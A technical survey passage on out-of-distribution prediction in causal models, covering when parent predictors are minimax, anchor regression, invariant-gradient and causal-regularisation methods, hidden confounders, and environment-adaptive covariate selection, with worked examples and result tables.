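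The worst-case risk is infinite only because the interventions have no limit, as with the small weight on X2 under Theorem 4. If b differs from β by 0.001 in one coefficient, that covariate has to reach 1,000 before the squared error rises by 1. *01 - From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation* (2023), a set of notes on Meinshausen's article, gives the worst-case risk as the noise variance for the right coefficients and as infinite for any wrong ones. The second claim requires unlimited interventions.

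Uniqueness does not require unbounded interventions. Suppose hard interventions set all the covariates to values from a bounded set that spans every direction. Then any b ≠ β makes an error at one or more of these values, so its worst-case risk exceeds σ². "Arbitrarily strong" therefore combines two properties that can vary separately: how far an intervention moves the covariates, and whether it cuts their dependence on Y.

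### When one strong intervention is enough

An intervention is called strong if, after it, the non-parents carry no information about Y beyond what the parents provide. When Y has additive noise of constant variance, the class needs to contain only one such intervention.

Suppose Y = f_PA(X_PA) + ε_Y, where ε_Y has variance σ². The prediction error of the parent predictor f_PA is ε_Y, so its risk is σ² in every environment. Under the strong intervention, f_PA is the conditional mean of Y given all the covariates, so no function has a risk below σ² there. Every function therefore has a worst-case risk of at least σ², and f_PA attains this bound.

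This argument does not use densities, a product measure or continuity. In the three-variable example, the class can consist of just two environments, one with the instrument connected and one in which it produces noise of variance 3. The combined predictor has a risk of 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second, while X1 has a risk of 1 in both. No function of X1 and X2 keeps both risks below 1.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove this in a model that also allows hidden confounders. The outcome is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function. The noise ξ has mean zero and may depend on an unobserved variable H that also affects X. They call an intervention confounding-removing if it leaves X independent of H. They prove that f is a minimax solution if the class of interventions contains at least one such intervention (Proposition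 3.1).

The proof compares f with another function g in an environment e:

R_e(g) = E_e[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E_e[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))].

The middle term is the risk of f, which is the same in every environment. Only the last term can be negative, so g can improve on f only if its difference from f is correlated with the noise. A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of ξ, so the last term is zero and g cannot have a lower risk than f.

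This model also covers a descendant of Y once the equations are rewritten. In the three-variable example, setting H equal to the noise ε gives Y = X1 + H and X2 = X1 + H + η, with the same training distribution as before. Unplugging the instrument is then a confounding-removing intervention. For the combined predictor, the three terms in training are 0.5, 1 and −1, which add up to 0.5. After the instrument is unplugged, with v = 3, they are 1, 1 and 0.

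Christiansen and colleagues use the rewritten model only to generate the right distributions, so its arrows do not have to be the true ones. However, the model excludes direct interventions on Y. If the original system contains further hidden variables, an intervention on a covariate may also become an intervention on H, which the framework does not allow.

### Classes without a strong intervention

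A shift adds an amount to X2 but leaves it connected to Y, so X2 remains informative about Y. No such shift is a strong intervention. The causal function can still minimise worst-case risk if the shifts are unlimited in size and it is compared only with linear functions.

Proposition 3.2 of Christiansen and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for the causal function to be the only minimax solution among linear functions. The condition concerns the smallest mean square, in each environment, of any linear combination of the covariates whose coefficient vector has length 1. This minimum must have no upper bound over the class. Random shifts satisfy the condition if their variance grows without bound in every direction, but a fixed shift of several covariates does not, because it leaves some linear combinations of them unchanged.

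The proof relies on a bound that is useful in its own right (Proposition 3.3). Let s² be the variance of ξ, and let D² be the mean square of f(X) − g(X) in some environment. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term in the decomposition above is at least −2Ds, so

R_e(g) ≥ D² + s² − 2Ds = (D − s)².

If g does at least as well as f in the worst case, its risk is at most s² in every environment. Then D ≤ 2s, so the mean squared distance between g and the causal function f is at most 4s² in every environment. Under the condition of Proposition 3.2, this distance is unbounded across environments for any two different linear functions, so no other linear function can match the worst-case risk of f.

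The factor 4 cannot be smaller for functions that only match the risk of f. Suppose the instrument is perfect, so that X2 = Y, and the class contains only this environment. The predictor 2·X2 − X1 has error −ε and therefore the same risk as X1, but it differs from X1 by 2ε, which has mean square 4.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, also find that the causal parameter is minimax in linear models when independent additive interventions of any size act on the covariates. The class defined in the paper is broader and places no common bound on the noise of Y. Under the definition as written, every linear predictor has infinite worst-case risk, so the causal parameter is minimax only trivially, as is every other parameter. The result holds as intended if the interventions are restricted to the covariates.

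When the shifts are limited, f_PA may no longer be minimax. Suppose the only interventions shift X2 by a fixed amount c between −1 and 1. Among linear predictors, the minimax choice is (2·X1 + X2)/3. Its risk is (5 + c²)/9, which is at most 0.67, compared with a worst-case risk of 1 for the predictor X1.

This gain depends on knowing the limit. A shift of 2 removes the gain, and a shift of 10 raises the risk to 11.67. Christiansen and colleagues generalise this in Proposition 3.4. A minimax solution for one class of interventions has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal function over any subset of that class, but it can have arbitrarily higher risk over a class that contains other interventions.

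### When the noise variance changes

The constant-risk argument fails if the variance of Y depends on its parents, as in Y = X1 + max(1, |X1|)·ε, where ε has variance 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of X1 | 3 | 0 |
| Variance of Y given X1 | 9 | 1 |
| X2 | equal to Y | pure noise |
| Risk of X1 (the parent predictor) | 9 | 1 |
| Risk of X1·X2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor X1·X2/3 equals X2 when X1 is 3 and 0 when X1 is 0, so it uses the instrument only where the instrument is perfect. Its worst-case risk is 1, compared with 9 for f_PA. Because it is continuous, a restriction to continuous functions would not exclude it.

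The class contains a strong intervention, which produces environment 2, and f_PA is the best predictor there. But f_PA's risk is highest in environment 1, where a better predictor exists. The distribution of Y given X1 is invariant in this example, yet f_PA is far from minimax. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the minimax property of causal coefficients as a direct implication of invariance, but their linear result holds because its class is large enough to contain all interventions on the covariates.

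Adding a third environment, in which X1 = 3 and X2 is pure noise, restores the result. The variance of Y there is 9, so every predictor has a risk of at least 9. The addition works because it pairs the worst parent values with an uninformative X2.

More generally, f_PA is minimax whenever its worst-case risk over the strong interventions in the class equals its worst-case risk over the whole class. No predictor has a lower risk than f_PA in any strong environment, so every predictor's worst-case risk is at least that of f_PA over the strong interventions. With constant variance, f_PA's two worst-case risks are equal if the class contains at least one strong intervention. In 𝒫_PA they are equal because the product-density construction gives a strong copy of every environment. For a class between these extremes, such as the fixed classes in the 2026 theorem of Kühne and colleagues, the forecaster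 has to check how the interventions on the parents combine with those on the other covariates.

### When the parent predictor is the only minimiser

Under Proposition 3.1 of Christiansen and colleagues, the causal function is a minimax solution, but there may be others. Suppose the unplugged instrument always reads exactly 0, and the class contains only this environment and the training one. X1 has a worst-case risk of 1, and no predictor has a lower one. A rule that uses X1 when the instrument reads exactly 0 and (X1 + X2)/2 otherwise also has a worst-case risk of 1, but its training risk is 0.5. The linear predictor X1 + X2/3 also ties with X1 in the worst case, and its training risk is 0.67. A forecaster who was sure the instrument could fail only in this way would have no reason to use X1 alone.

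Suppose f_PA reaches its worst-case risk in a strong environment. Any departure from f_PA adds its mean square to the risk there, as it did under the product density, so another predictor can tie with f_PA only if the two are equal with probability 1 in that environment. If the instrument is stuck at 0, they need to agree only at X2 = 0, but if it produces normal noise, they must agree for practically all readings, which makes f_PA unique except on sets of probability zero.

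Bing and colleagues prove uniqueness at every point, including for non-linear functions, by allowing hard interventions that set all the covariates to any combination of values. Their Lemma 1 assumes additive noise. If a function f differs from f_PA at some x, then f has a risk of σ² plus the squared difference under the intervention that sets X to x, so its worst-case risk exceeds σ². They also assume that Y is not a parent of any covariate, but the proof does not need this because the interventions overwrite every mechanism through which Y could affect the covariates.

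When the variance changes, other predictors can tie with f_PA even under all these interventions, as in Theorem 4. In the two-environment example with the third environment added, the worst-case risk is 9 and the variance at X1 = 0 is 1, so a forecast there can be off by up to √8 (about 2.8) and still tie with f_PA.

### Learning the minimiser beyond the training range

Even if f_PA is the unique minimiser, a forecaster can use it outside the training range only by extrapolating. Christiansen and colleagues therefore ask separately when the training distribution determines a predictor whose worst-case risk is as close as desired to the minimum.

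If the class contains a confounding-removing intervention and the covariates stay within their training range, it is enough that the training distribution identifies the causal function on that range. If interventions take the covariates outside that range, it is sufficient to assume also that any two candidate functions that agree on the training range agree everywhere. Linear functions satisfy this assumption when the training covariates vary in every direction. Functions that may curve within the training range but continue as straight lines outside it also satisfy it. For sufficiently flexible classes of functions, the assumption is also necessary, because two candidates could fit the training data equally well but differ outside the training range.

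To test what happens when the assumption is false, Christiansen and colleagues simulated causal functions that curved outside the inner 90% of the training range and fitted them with a method that extrapolates linearly. The worst-case risk rose with the curvature, but linear extrapolation still helped even when the true function was far from linear.

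## Interventions of limited strength, 2018–2026

The parent predictor is minimax when interventions can change the other covariates arbitrarily, but most real disturbances are milder. A measuring instrument, for example, may drift by a few units and still respond to the quantity it measures. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' main practical objection to causal prediction is that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, so a forecaster who discards every non-causal covariate loses accuracy to guard against shifts that cannot happen. In simulations by Kühne and colleagues, a predictor that used all the covariates did well under weak interventions, and its error rose sharply only as the limit on intervention strength grew.

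### A limited shift in the three-variable example

X1 and Y = X1 + ε are as before, and X2 = Y + η + D. The shift D is independent of X1, ε and η, and its mean square E[D²] is at most c. D may be random or constant.

If the weights on X1 and X2 do not add up to 1, a multiple of X1 remains in the error and can only increase the risk. The best linear predictor therefore has the form (1 − b)X1 + bX2. Its error is

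(1 − b)ε − bη − bD,

so its worst-case risk, reached when E[D²] = c, is

(1 − b)² + b²(1 + c).

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 1/(2 + c), and the worst-case risk is then (1 + c)/(2 + c).

No nonlinear predictor has a lower worst-case risk. Suppose D is normal with mean 0 and variance c, which the limit allows. All the variables are then jointly normal, and X2 − X1 = ε + η + D has variance 2 + c and covariance 1 with ε. The conditional mean of Y is therefore X1 + (X2 − X1)/(2 + c), which is the same linear predictor. Every function of X1 and X2 has a risk of at least (1 + c)/(2 + c) under this shift, and the linear predictor never exceeds that value under any allowed shift. The linear predictor and the normal shift therefore form a saddle point, where neither the forecaster nor an opponent who chooses the shift can gain by changing their choice alone.

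| Limit c | Weight on X2 | Risk with no shift | Worst-case risk within the limit | Better than X1 while E[D²] is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 198 |
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The minimax predictor approaches X1 as c grows but never equals it for finite c. The last column, 2c + 2, gives the margin for error, so a forecaster can underestimate the mean square of the shift by a factor of two and still do better than the parent predictor.

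The gain can be much larger if the instrument is more accurate. If η were negligible and c were 0.1, the minimax risk would be 0.09, while the parent predictor's risk would still be 1.

These results depend on D being independent of ε. Without that condition, a limit of c = 1 makes the parent predictor minimax among all functions. The shift D = −ε has mean square 1 and turns X2 into X1 + η, as if the instrument measured X1 instead of Y. This is a strong intervention, so no predictor can have a risk below 1 under it. Unplugging the instrument is also a dependent shift. If X2 becomes noise with variance 3, this is equivalent to adding a D with mean square 6. A forecaster who set c = 6 would expect a risk of at most 0.875 but would get 1.06. A limit on the size of the shift is therefore useful only if X2 also stays connected to Y.

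Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give a formula for the worst-case risk in general linear models. They assume that shifts are independent of the noise and that their second-moment matrix is at most M. Minimising the formula gives the weights

w = β + (Σ + M)⁻¹κ.

Here β is the causal parameter, Σ is the covariance matrix of the covariates without shifts, and κ is their covariance with the noise of Y. As M grows in every direction, the second term vanishes and w approaches β. In the three-variable example κ is (0, 1), and the formula gives the weights found above. A forecaster has to choose M to use the formula, and several methods derive M from differences within the training data.

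### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues first posted in 2018 and published in 2021, requires an observed variable A that no other variable in the model affects. This anchor can be, for example, a label for the hospital or laboratory batch that a data point came from. For a linear predictor w·X, let r = Y − w·X be the prediction error and P_A r the best linear prediction of that error from A. The method chooses w to minimise

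E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ·E[(P_A r)²].

The second term, weighted by γ, measures how much of the error the anchor can explain. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0 the second term drops out, and the method minimises only the error that the anchor can't explain.

The objective equals the worst-case risk over a precise class of shifts. In the linear model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the anchor adds a vector a to the assignments of the other variables in training. In the future a different vector v, independent of the noise, takes its place. The class contains every v with

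E[vvᵀ] ⪯ γ·E[aaᵀ],

where ⪯ means that in no direction is the mean square of v more than γ times that of a. The proof uses the linearity of the model. The prediction error is a noise part plus a shift part, and the noise part is the same in every environment. In training, the noise part gives the first term of the objective and the shift part gives the second. Shifts with γ times the mean square multiply the second term by γ.

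Suppose a fair coin adds +1 or −1 to X2 in training in the three-variable example, and the forecaster uses the coin as the anchor. The objective is then (1 − b)² + b² + γb², so γ has the same role as c. Least squares already gives X2 a weight of 1/3, because the training data contain shifts with mean square 1.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the effect of γ in a model with a hidden variable H:

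X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

A again takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and H and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but X also carries information about H, so a larger coefficient predicts better when shifts are small. The table gives the risks when a fixed shift of X replaces A.

| γ | Coefficient of X | Risk with no shift | Risk with a shift of 1.8 | Risk with a shift of 5 |
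|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the predictor is minimax for shifts up to √5, about 2.24. It has lower risk than the causal coefficient for shifts up to about 3.46.

As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression tends to a predictor whose error is uncorrelated with the anchors, if one exists. If there are several, it tends to the one with the lowest training risk. When a unique predictor minimises the part of the error explained by the anchors, the limit is two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental variables method. This limit equals the causal parameter if the anchors affect Y only through the covariates, are unrelated to hidden confounders, and move the covariates in every direction.

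The last condition is not always necessary. In the example where the coin shifts X2, the limit is the parent predictor even though nothing shifts X1, because no hidden variable affects both X1 and Y. But if the coin shifts X1 instead, anchor regression returns (X1 + X2)/2 for every γ and in the limit, because that predictor's error does not depend on X1. The method then provides no protection against a shift of X2.

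One can also interpret γ without a causal model. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, the objective equals a quantile of the mean squared error given A. To minimise the 95% quantile, one sets γ to about 3.84, the 95% quantile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as a multiple of the variation seen in training, and suggests leaving out one environment at a time and choosing the γ with the best worst-case performance on those left out. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) extends the method to rare shifts.

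### Invariant gradients

When the anchor variable is the environment label, anchor regression responds only to differences in means between environments. If the instrument is noisier in one environment but has the same average reading, the label explains none of the error, and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares predictor for every positive γ.

Shen and colleagues remove this restriction with distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It compares the risk in each environment e with the risk in a reference environment 0, and minimises

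R_0(w) + γ·Σ ω_e(R_e(w) − R_0(w)),

where the weights ω_e are non-negative and add up to 1. Changes in variance affect the risks, so DRIG can use them. Suppose half the training data come from an environment in which X2 has an extra independent shift with mean 0 and variance 4. In the three-variable example the objective is then (1 − b)² + b² + 2γb², so DRIG protects against shifts with mean square up to 2γ.

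The general class concerns the total noise vector n, meaning the noise in all the assignments together with any shift. Let N_e be its second-moment matrix in environment e. DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all n with

E[nnᵀ] ⪯ N_0 + γ·Σ ω_e(N_e − N_0).

The theorem assumes a linear model with the same coefficients in every environment, and a reference environment whose noise is smallest in every direction. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the second of two environments adds a shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to a single covariate. With γ = 5, DRIG protects against shifts in that covariate with a mean square of up to 3.125, whereas anchor regression protects only up to 1.125.

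As γ goes to infinity, DRIG selects the predictor with the lowest risk in the reference environment among those with invariant gradients. A predictor has invariant gradients if a small change in its weights would have the same effect on the average risk as on the reference risk. Shen and colleagues show that this limit is the causal parameter if the interventions move the covariates in every direction and affect neither Y nor any hidden variable. Two environments can be enough if the shifts vary in all directions, whereas using environment labels as instruments requires more environments than covariates.

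Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, note that the DRIG objective can also be minimised over nonlinear predictors, but that the theorem does not extend to them. They also propose a method for data from a single environment, which reweights the observations according to their predicted values and penalises predictors whose risk changes as a result. As the penalty grows, the method recovers the causal function if the noise of Y is independent of that function and an orthogonality condition also holds.

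### Causal regularisation

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, start from two datasets, one undisturbed and one in which an unobserved shift has moved the covariates. They assume a linear model in which the shift is uncorrelated with the noise and does not act on Y. Let R_0 and R_A be the risks in the two datasets. The worst-case risk over shifts with at most 1 + τ times the second moments of the observed one is

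½(R_A + R_0) + ½(1 + 2τ)(R_A − R_0).

Kania and Wit call this the worst-risk decomposition. It separates a predictor's overall accuracy from the stability of its risk. Rearranging it gives R_0 + (1 + τ)(R_A − R_0), which is the DRIG objective for two environments with all the weight on the shifted one and γ = 1 + τ.

As τ goes to infinity, the risk difference dominates. Kania and Wit show that it equals (w − β)ᵀG(w − β), where G is the difference between the covariates' second-moment matrices in the two datasets. If the shift moves the covariates in every direction, G is invertible, and the risk difference is zero only when w equals the causal parameter β. The limit is then the causal Dantzig, an earlier estimator that chooses weights to make the covariance between covariates and prediction error the same in both datasets. On gene-knockout data, causal regularisation with a cross-validated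 penalty had a lower test risk than the causal Dantzig in every case.

Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, allow several shifted environments, shifts of Y itself and coefficients that vary at random. Their class contains shifts up to γ times as strong as some weighted combination of the observed ones. If the observed shifts have mean zero and are uncorrelated between environments, the worst-case risk is

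γ·max R_e(w) − (γ − 1)·R_0(w),

where the maximum is over the shifted environments. Each predictor therefore faces the environment that is hardest for it, whereas DRIG uses fixed weights. As γ goes to infinity, the minimiser makes the largest excess over R_0 as small as possible. If the coefficients are fixed and no shift acts on Y, the causal parameter reduces every excess to zero. It is the only predictor to do so if the shifts together cover all directions.

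Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, dispense with the linear causal model and with the undisturbed dataset. They require only two environments with finite second moments. Without an undisturbed dataset, the risk difference can be negative for some predictors, and a large penalty on it would then have no minimum. They therefore replace the negative eigenvalues of G with their absolute values. Call the resulting non-negative penalty R⁺, and let R_1 and R_2 be the risks in the two environments. Their objective,

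½(R_1 + R_2) + ½γR⁺,

equals the worst-case risk over all distributions whose second-moment matrix stays below a matching bound. This class need not correspond to interventions, and some of its members may be impossible in the system that produced the data.

At γ = 0 the method is pooled least squares. As γ goes to infinity, it approaches weights at which R_1 and R_2 have equal gradients. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this limit is the causal parameter if the mean of Y given its parents is linear and the same in every environment, the average product of each covariate with the causal prediction error is also the same in every environment, and G is invertible. In one of their simulations, the second environment shifts Y as well as the two covariates. The causal parameter is (1, 0), but the estimated limit is (0.44, −0.92), which relies mainly on a covariate that Y causes. That covariate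 is useful under this class of shifts because the shift of Y also affects it.

Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by minimising R⁺ on held-out data, which gives γ = 9.2 in this simulation. With unlimited data, R⁺ would never increase with γ, so minimising it would give no grounds for choosing a finite value. The chosen γ therefore depends on how precisely the data determine the limit and does not estimate how strong future shifts will be.

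### Reaching the parent predictor in the limit

No independent shift of X2 is a strong intervention, but Kühne and colleagues show in Proposition 6 that it is enough for the extra information in X2 about Y to vanish in the limit. They state the result for an invariant set called the stable blanket, which in the three-variable example is just {X1}. For every environment e in the class, the class must contain a sequence of environments e₁, e₂, … such that

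1. the covariates in S have the same joint distribution in every e_j as in e, and
2. the risk of f_S in e_j, minus the lowest risk that any predictor can have there, tends to zero.

Under this condition f_S minimises the worst-case risk among all measurable functions. Let f be any predictor. Its risk in e_j is at least the lowest possible risk there, which is the risk of f_S minus the gap in condition 2. The risk of f_S depends only on the distribution of the covariates in S, so by condition 1 it is the same in e_j as in e. As the gap closes, it follows that the worst-case risk of f is at least R_e(f_S). This holds for every e, so the worst-case risk of f is at least that of f_S.

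In the example, let D be normal with variance c. Shifting X2 does not affect X1, so condition 1 holds. The parent predictor has risk 1 and the best predictor has risk (1 + c)/(2 + c), so the gap is 1/(2 + c). The gap is 0.25 at c = 2 and 0.01 at c = 98, and tends to zero as c grows. If the class contains normal shifts of every variance, X1 is therefore minimax among all functions, linear or not. If c has a finite upper limit, the gap never falls below its value at that limit, so the condition on the gap fails.

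The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the class contains only fixed shifts of X2, the best predictor for a shift of size t subtracts t from X2, and the gap is always 0.5. X1 is still minimax if t can take any value. A predictor's worst-case risk over all t is at least its average risk when t is normally distributed, and that average is its risk under a random normal shift.

### The case for an unlimited class

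Limited-shift methods need an estimate of how strong future shifts will be and which covariates they will affect, which the unbounded result does not. Shen and colleagues write that without test data the user has to choose γ from domain expertise. Leaving out one environment at a time lets the user choose γ from data, but this choice reflects only differences as large as those between the training environments.

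Underestimating future shifts can also do more harm than overestimating them. In the three-variable example, a forecaster who uses X1 when a limit c really holds has a worst-case risk 1/(2 + c) above the minimum, which is never more than 0.5. A forecaster who assumes c = 2 and meets a shift with mean square 98 has a risk of 6.75, and larger shifts raise it without limit. Kostin and colleagues recommend that a forecaster with no knowledge of future shifts choose a bound M that is large in every direction, which moves the predictor back towards the causal parameter. But if M includes directions that never varied in training, the data may not identify the minimax predictor.

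The unbounded result instead requires the forecaster to know or be able to identify the parents of Y. Shen and colleagues note that training data often cannot identify the causal parameter, especially when the interventions do not act on every variable. DRIG's guarantee still holds in that case, because it covers only multiples of the shifts in the training data.

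## Hidden causes, missing parents and changes to the outcome's mechanism

Limiting the strength of interventions does not change the model's structure. The proof that the parents form an invariant set also assumes that no intervention acts on Y (step 1), that no hidden variable affects both Y and one of its parents (step 2), and that every parent of Y is observed (step 3).

### A hidden common cause

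Let H be an unobserved variable, and let

X = H + ε_X

Y = X + H + ε_Y,

where H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the variance of X comes from H, so the best guess of H given X is X/2. The conditional mean of Y is therefore 1.5X. Its error has variance 0.5 from H and 1 from ε_Y, for a risk of 1.5. The causal function keeps only the direct effect of X and predicts Y by X. It misses by H + ε_Y and has a risk of 2.

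An intervention on X changes what X reveals about H:

| Assignment of X | Best predictor | Lowest possible risk | Risk of 1.5X | Risk of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H + ε_X (training) | 1.5X | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| independent noise, variance 2 | X | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| the constant 4 | X | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| H | 2X | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| −H | 0 | 1 | 3.25 | 2 |

Step 2 fails because the part of Y that X does not produce, H + ε_Y, is correlated with X in training. The conditional mean is therefore not invariant. Theorem 4 still holds for the family of distributions in which Y given X is the same as in training, and 1.5X is minimax over that family. But interventions on X produce distributions outside the family. Step 5 of the theorem's proof requires the same conditional mean in every environment, so it does not apply to them.

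The causal function can still be minimax. Its risk is 2 under every intervention on X, and by the result of Christiansen and colleagues it is minimax for any class containing an intervention that removes H's effect on X. It is not minimax if the class contains only the training environment and the one where X copies H, because 1.5X has a risk of at most 1.5 in both.

Under what Peters and colleagues call weak invariance, the function that produces Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same, but the noise may depend on the parents. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, prove that a model with an additive hidden confounder keeps this weaker property. They also identify harmless hidden variables. If X affects Y only through an unobserved mediator, X replaces the mediator as a parent, and Y given X is fully invariant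 as long as no intervention acts on the mediator. A hidden cause that affects Y but none of its observed parents only adds to the noise, provided its distribution stays fixed.

### What confounded data can identify

A forecaster can use the causal function only if it can be identified from the data. In the example, X has variance 2, Y has variance 6 and their covariance is 3. A model with no hidden variable, Y = 1.5X plus independent noise of variance 1.5, produces the same distribution. If interventions on X have no limit, the minimax predictor is X under the model with the hidden variable and 1.5X under the model without it, and each predictor has unlimited worst-case risk if the other model is true. Christiansen and colleagues cite the linear normal model with one covariate as a case where the training distribution does not identify the causal function and generalisation fails.

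Kostin and colleagues respond to such ambiguity by considering every model compatible with the training distributions. They judge a predictor by its largest worst-case risk across these models.

Another remedy is an instrument, an observed variable Z that affects Y only through the covariates and is independent of the hidden variables. The usual methods look for a predictor whose error is uncorrelated with Z. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, require the error to be fully independent of Z, which can identify the causal function in more cases. One of their examples is

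X = Z·H + ε_X, Y = X + H + ε_Y.

The mean of X is 0 at every value of Z, so the error Y − bX is uncorrelated with Z for every coefficient b. But at Z = z its variance is

(1 + (1 − b)z)² + (1 − b)² + 1,

which changes with z unless b = 1. Independence therefore singles out the causal coefficient.

When several functions have errors independent of the instrument Z, Saengkyongam and colleagues combine the independence requirement with ordinary prediction error to favour the more accurate ones. They prove that the resulting predictor is worst-case optimal under sufficiently strong shifts of Z, even when the data do not identify the causal function. The guarantee does not cover direct interventions on X, because it concerns only changes in Z.

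### A parent that the predictor cannot see

Y can also have a parent that is independent of its observed parents but missing from the data. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an example of this kind. With U for the unobserved parent, it is

Y = X1 + U + ε

X2 = U − X1 + η,

where X1, U, ε and η are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X2 has no effect on Y, but it is a proxy for U, since X1 + X2 = U + η. The best guess of U is therefore (X1 + X2)/2, and the best predictor in the undisturbed environment is (3·X1 + X2)/2, with a risk of 1.5. The observed parent alone gives a risk of 2.

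| Environment | Risk of X1 | Risk of (3·X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| undisturbed | 2 | 1.5 |
| mean of U raised by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| noise of variance 8 added to X2 | 2 | 3.5 |

Raising the mean of U leaves the assignment of Y untouched, yet it changes the distribution of Y given X1. In general,

P_e(Y | X1) = ∫ P(Y | X1, U = u) P_e(u | X1) du.

The first factor is the stable mechanism, and the second describes the hidden parent U and can differ between environments. Step 3 of the invariance proof fails because the predictor cannot condition on U. If we instead treat U as part of Y's noise, step 1 fails because that noise no longer has a fixed distribution.

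No subset of X1 and X2 is invariant when the mean of U moves, but a good robust predictor may still exist. The error of 2·X1 + X2 is ε − η, so its risk is 2 however U changes. Any linear predictor that gives X2 a weight other than 1 leaves a multiple of U in its error. So if the mean of U can shift without limit and nothing else changes, 2·X1 + X2 is minimax among linear predictors, while predicting from the observed parent X1 alone has unlimited worst-case risk. If instead U stays the same and noise of unlimited variance can enter X2, the minimax linear predictor uses X1 alone, and 2·X1 + X2 has unlimited worst-case risk.

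### Choosing covariates for each environment

Because the better set of covariates depends on the shift, Zuo and Wang propose choosing it separately in each environment. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), fits one predictor for each candidate set on the pooled training data and measures each predictor's risk in every training environment. It then learns a rule that links these risks to summaries of the covariates, such as their variances and correlations. To apply the rule in a new environment, the forecaster needs only a batch of covariates without outcomes. For example, extra noise in X2 raises its variance relative to that of X1, which is a sign that the forecaster should drop X2.

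Zuo and Wang compared EACS with methods that use one predictor everywhere and with a contextual predictor, a linear model whose coefficients all vary with the same kind of summary. One dataset has 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather covariates and 730 environments, one for each day. The other has census records on income, with 51 environments, the US states and Puerto Rico. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out environments.

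| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all covariates | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bicycle data, invariant causal prediction returned the empty set every time, so it predicted a constant. EACS had about 4% lower error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had lower error than EACS. On the income data, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between groups of states.

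The argument for using EACS instead of the contextual predictor is that EACS has less to learn. In simulations of the example with U, the contextual predictor had the lower error, 1.81 against 2.11 for EACS. After Zuo and Wang added eight irrelevant covariates, the contextual predictor's error was 3.02 and that of EACS was 2.15. With no shifts in the training data, the errors were 3.45 and 2.42, respectively. On the income data, replacing the learned summary with a fixed one raised the contextual predictor's error to 1.18, mainly because it failed badly in Alaska, while the error of EACS stayed at 0.6152.

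The guarantee for EACS also differs from a minimax theorem. It bounds the average risk over new environments drawn from the same population as the training environments, relative to the best rule of the type considered. The risk in a rare environment can still be much higher than the average.

Some shifts also defeat every method that sees only the covariates. Raising the mean of U by δ and adding δ directly to X2 produce the same joint distribution of X1 and X2. The best predictors in the two environments differ by δ, so for any single predictor the average of the two risks is at least

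1.5 + δ²/4.

The predictor (3·X1 + X2)/2 has exactly this risk in both environments, so it is minimax for the pair. Predicting from the observed parent gives risks of 2 + δ² and 2. With δ = 4, the worst-case risk is 5.5 for the minimax predictor and 18 for the observed parent. More unlabelled data cannot reduce the worst-case risk below 5.5, and this bound grows without limit as δ increases. Doing better requires knowing which of the two shifts is plausible or obtaining some outcomes from the new environment.

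### Hidden confounding as an explanation for benchmark results

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) use hidden confounding to explain why models trained on all covariates often do better in new environments than models restricted to causal covariates. They consider a hidden variable U that affects both X and Y and is distributed differently in different environments.

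Pooling data from several environments can reverse the sign of a slope when a hidden cause U differs between them. Suppose U is constant within each environment, with X = U + ε_X and Y = X − 2U + ε_Y. Within every environment the slope of Y on X is 1. If U has variance 9 across environments and the noise terms have variance 1, the slope in the pooled data is −0.8. Adding the average of X in each environment as a second covariate brings the slope on X back to 1, because with enough data that average equals U. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues recovered the right direction by adding summaries of X for each environment, and predicted even better with a covariate that carried information about U.

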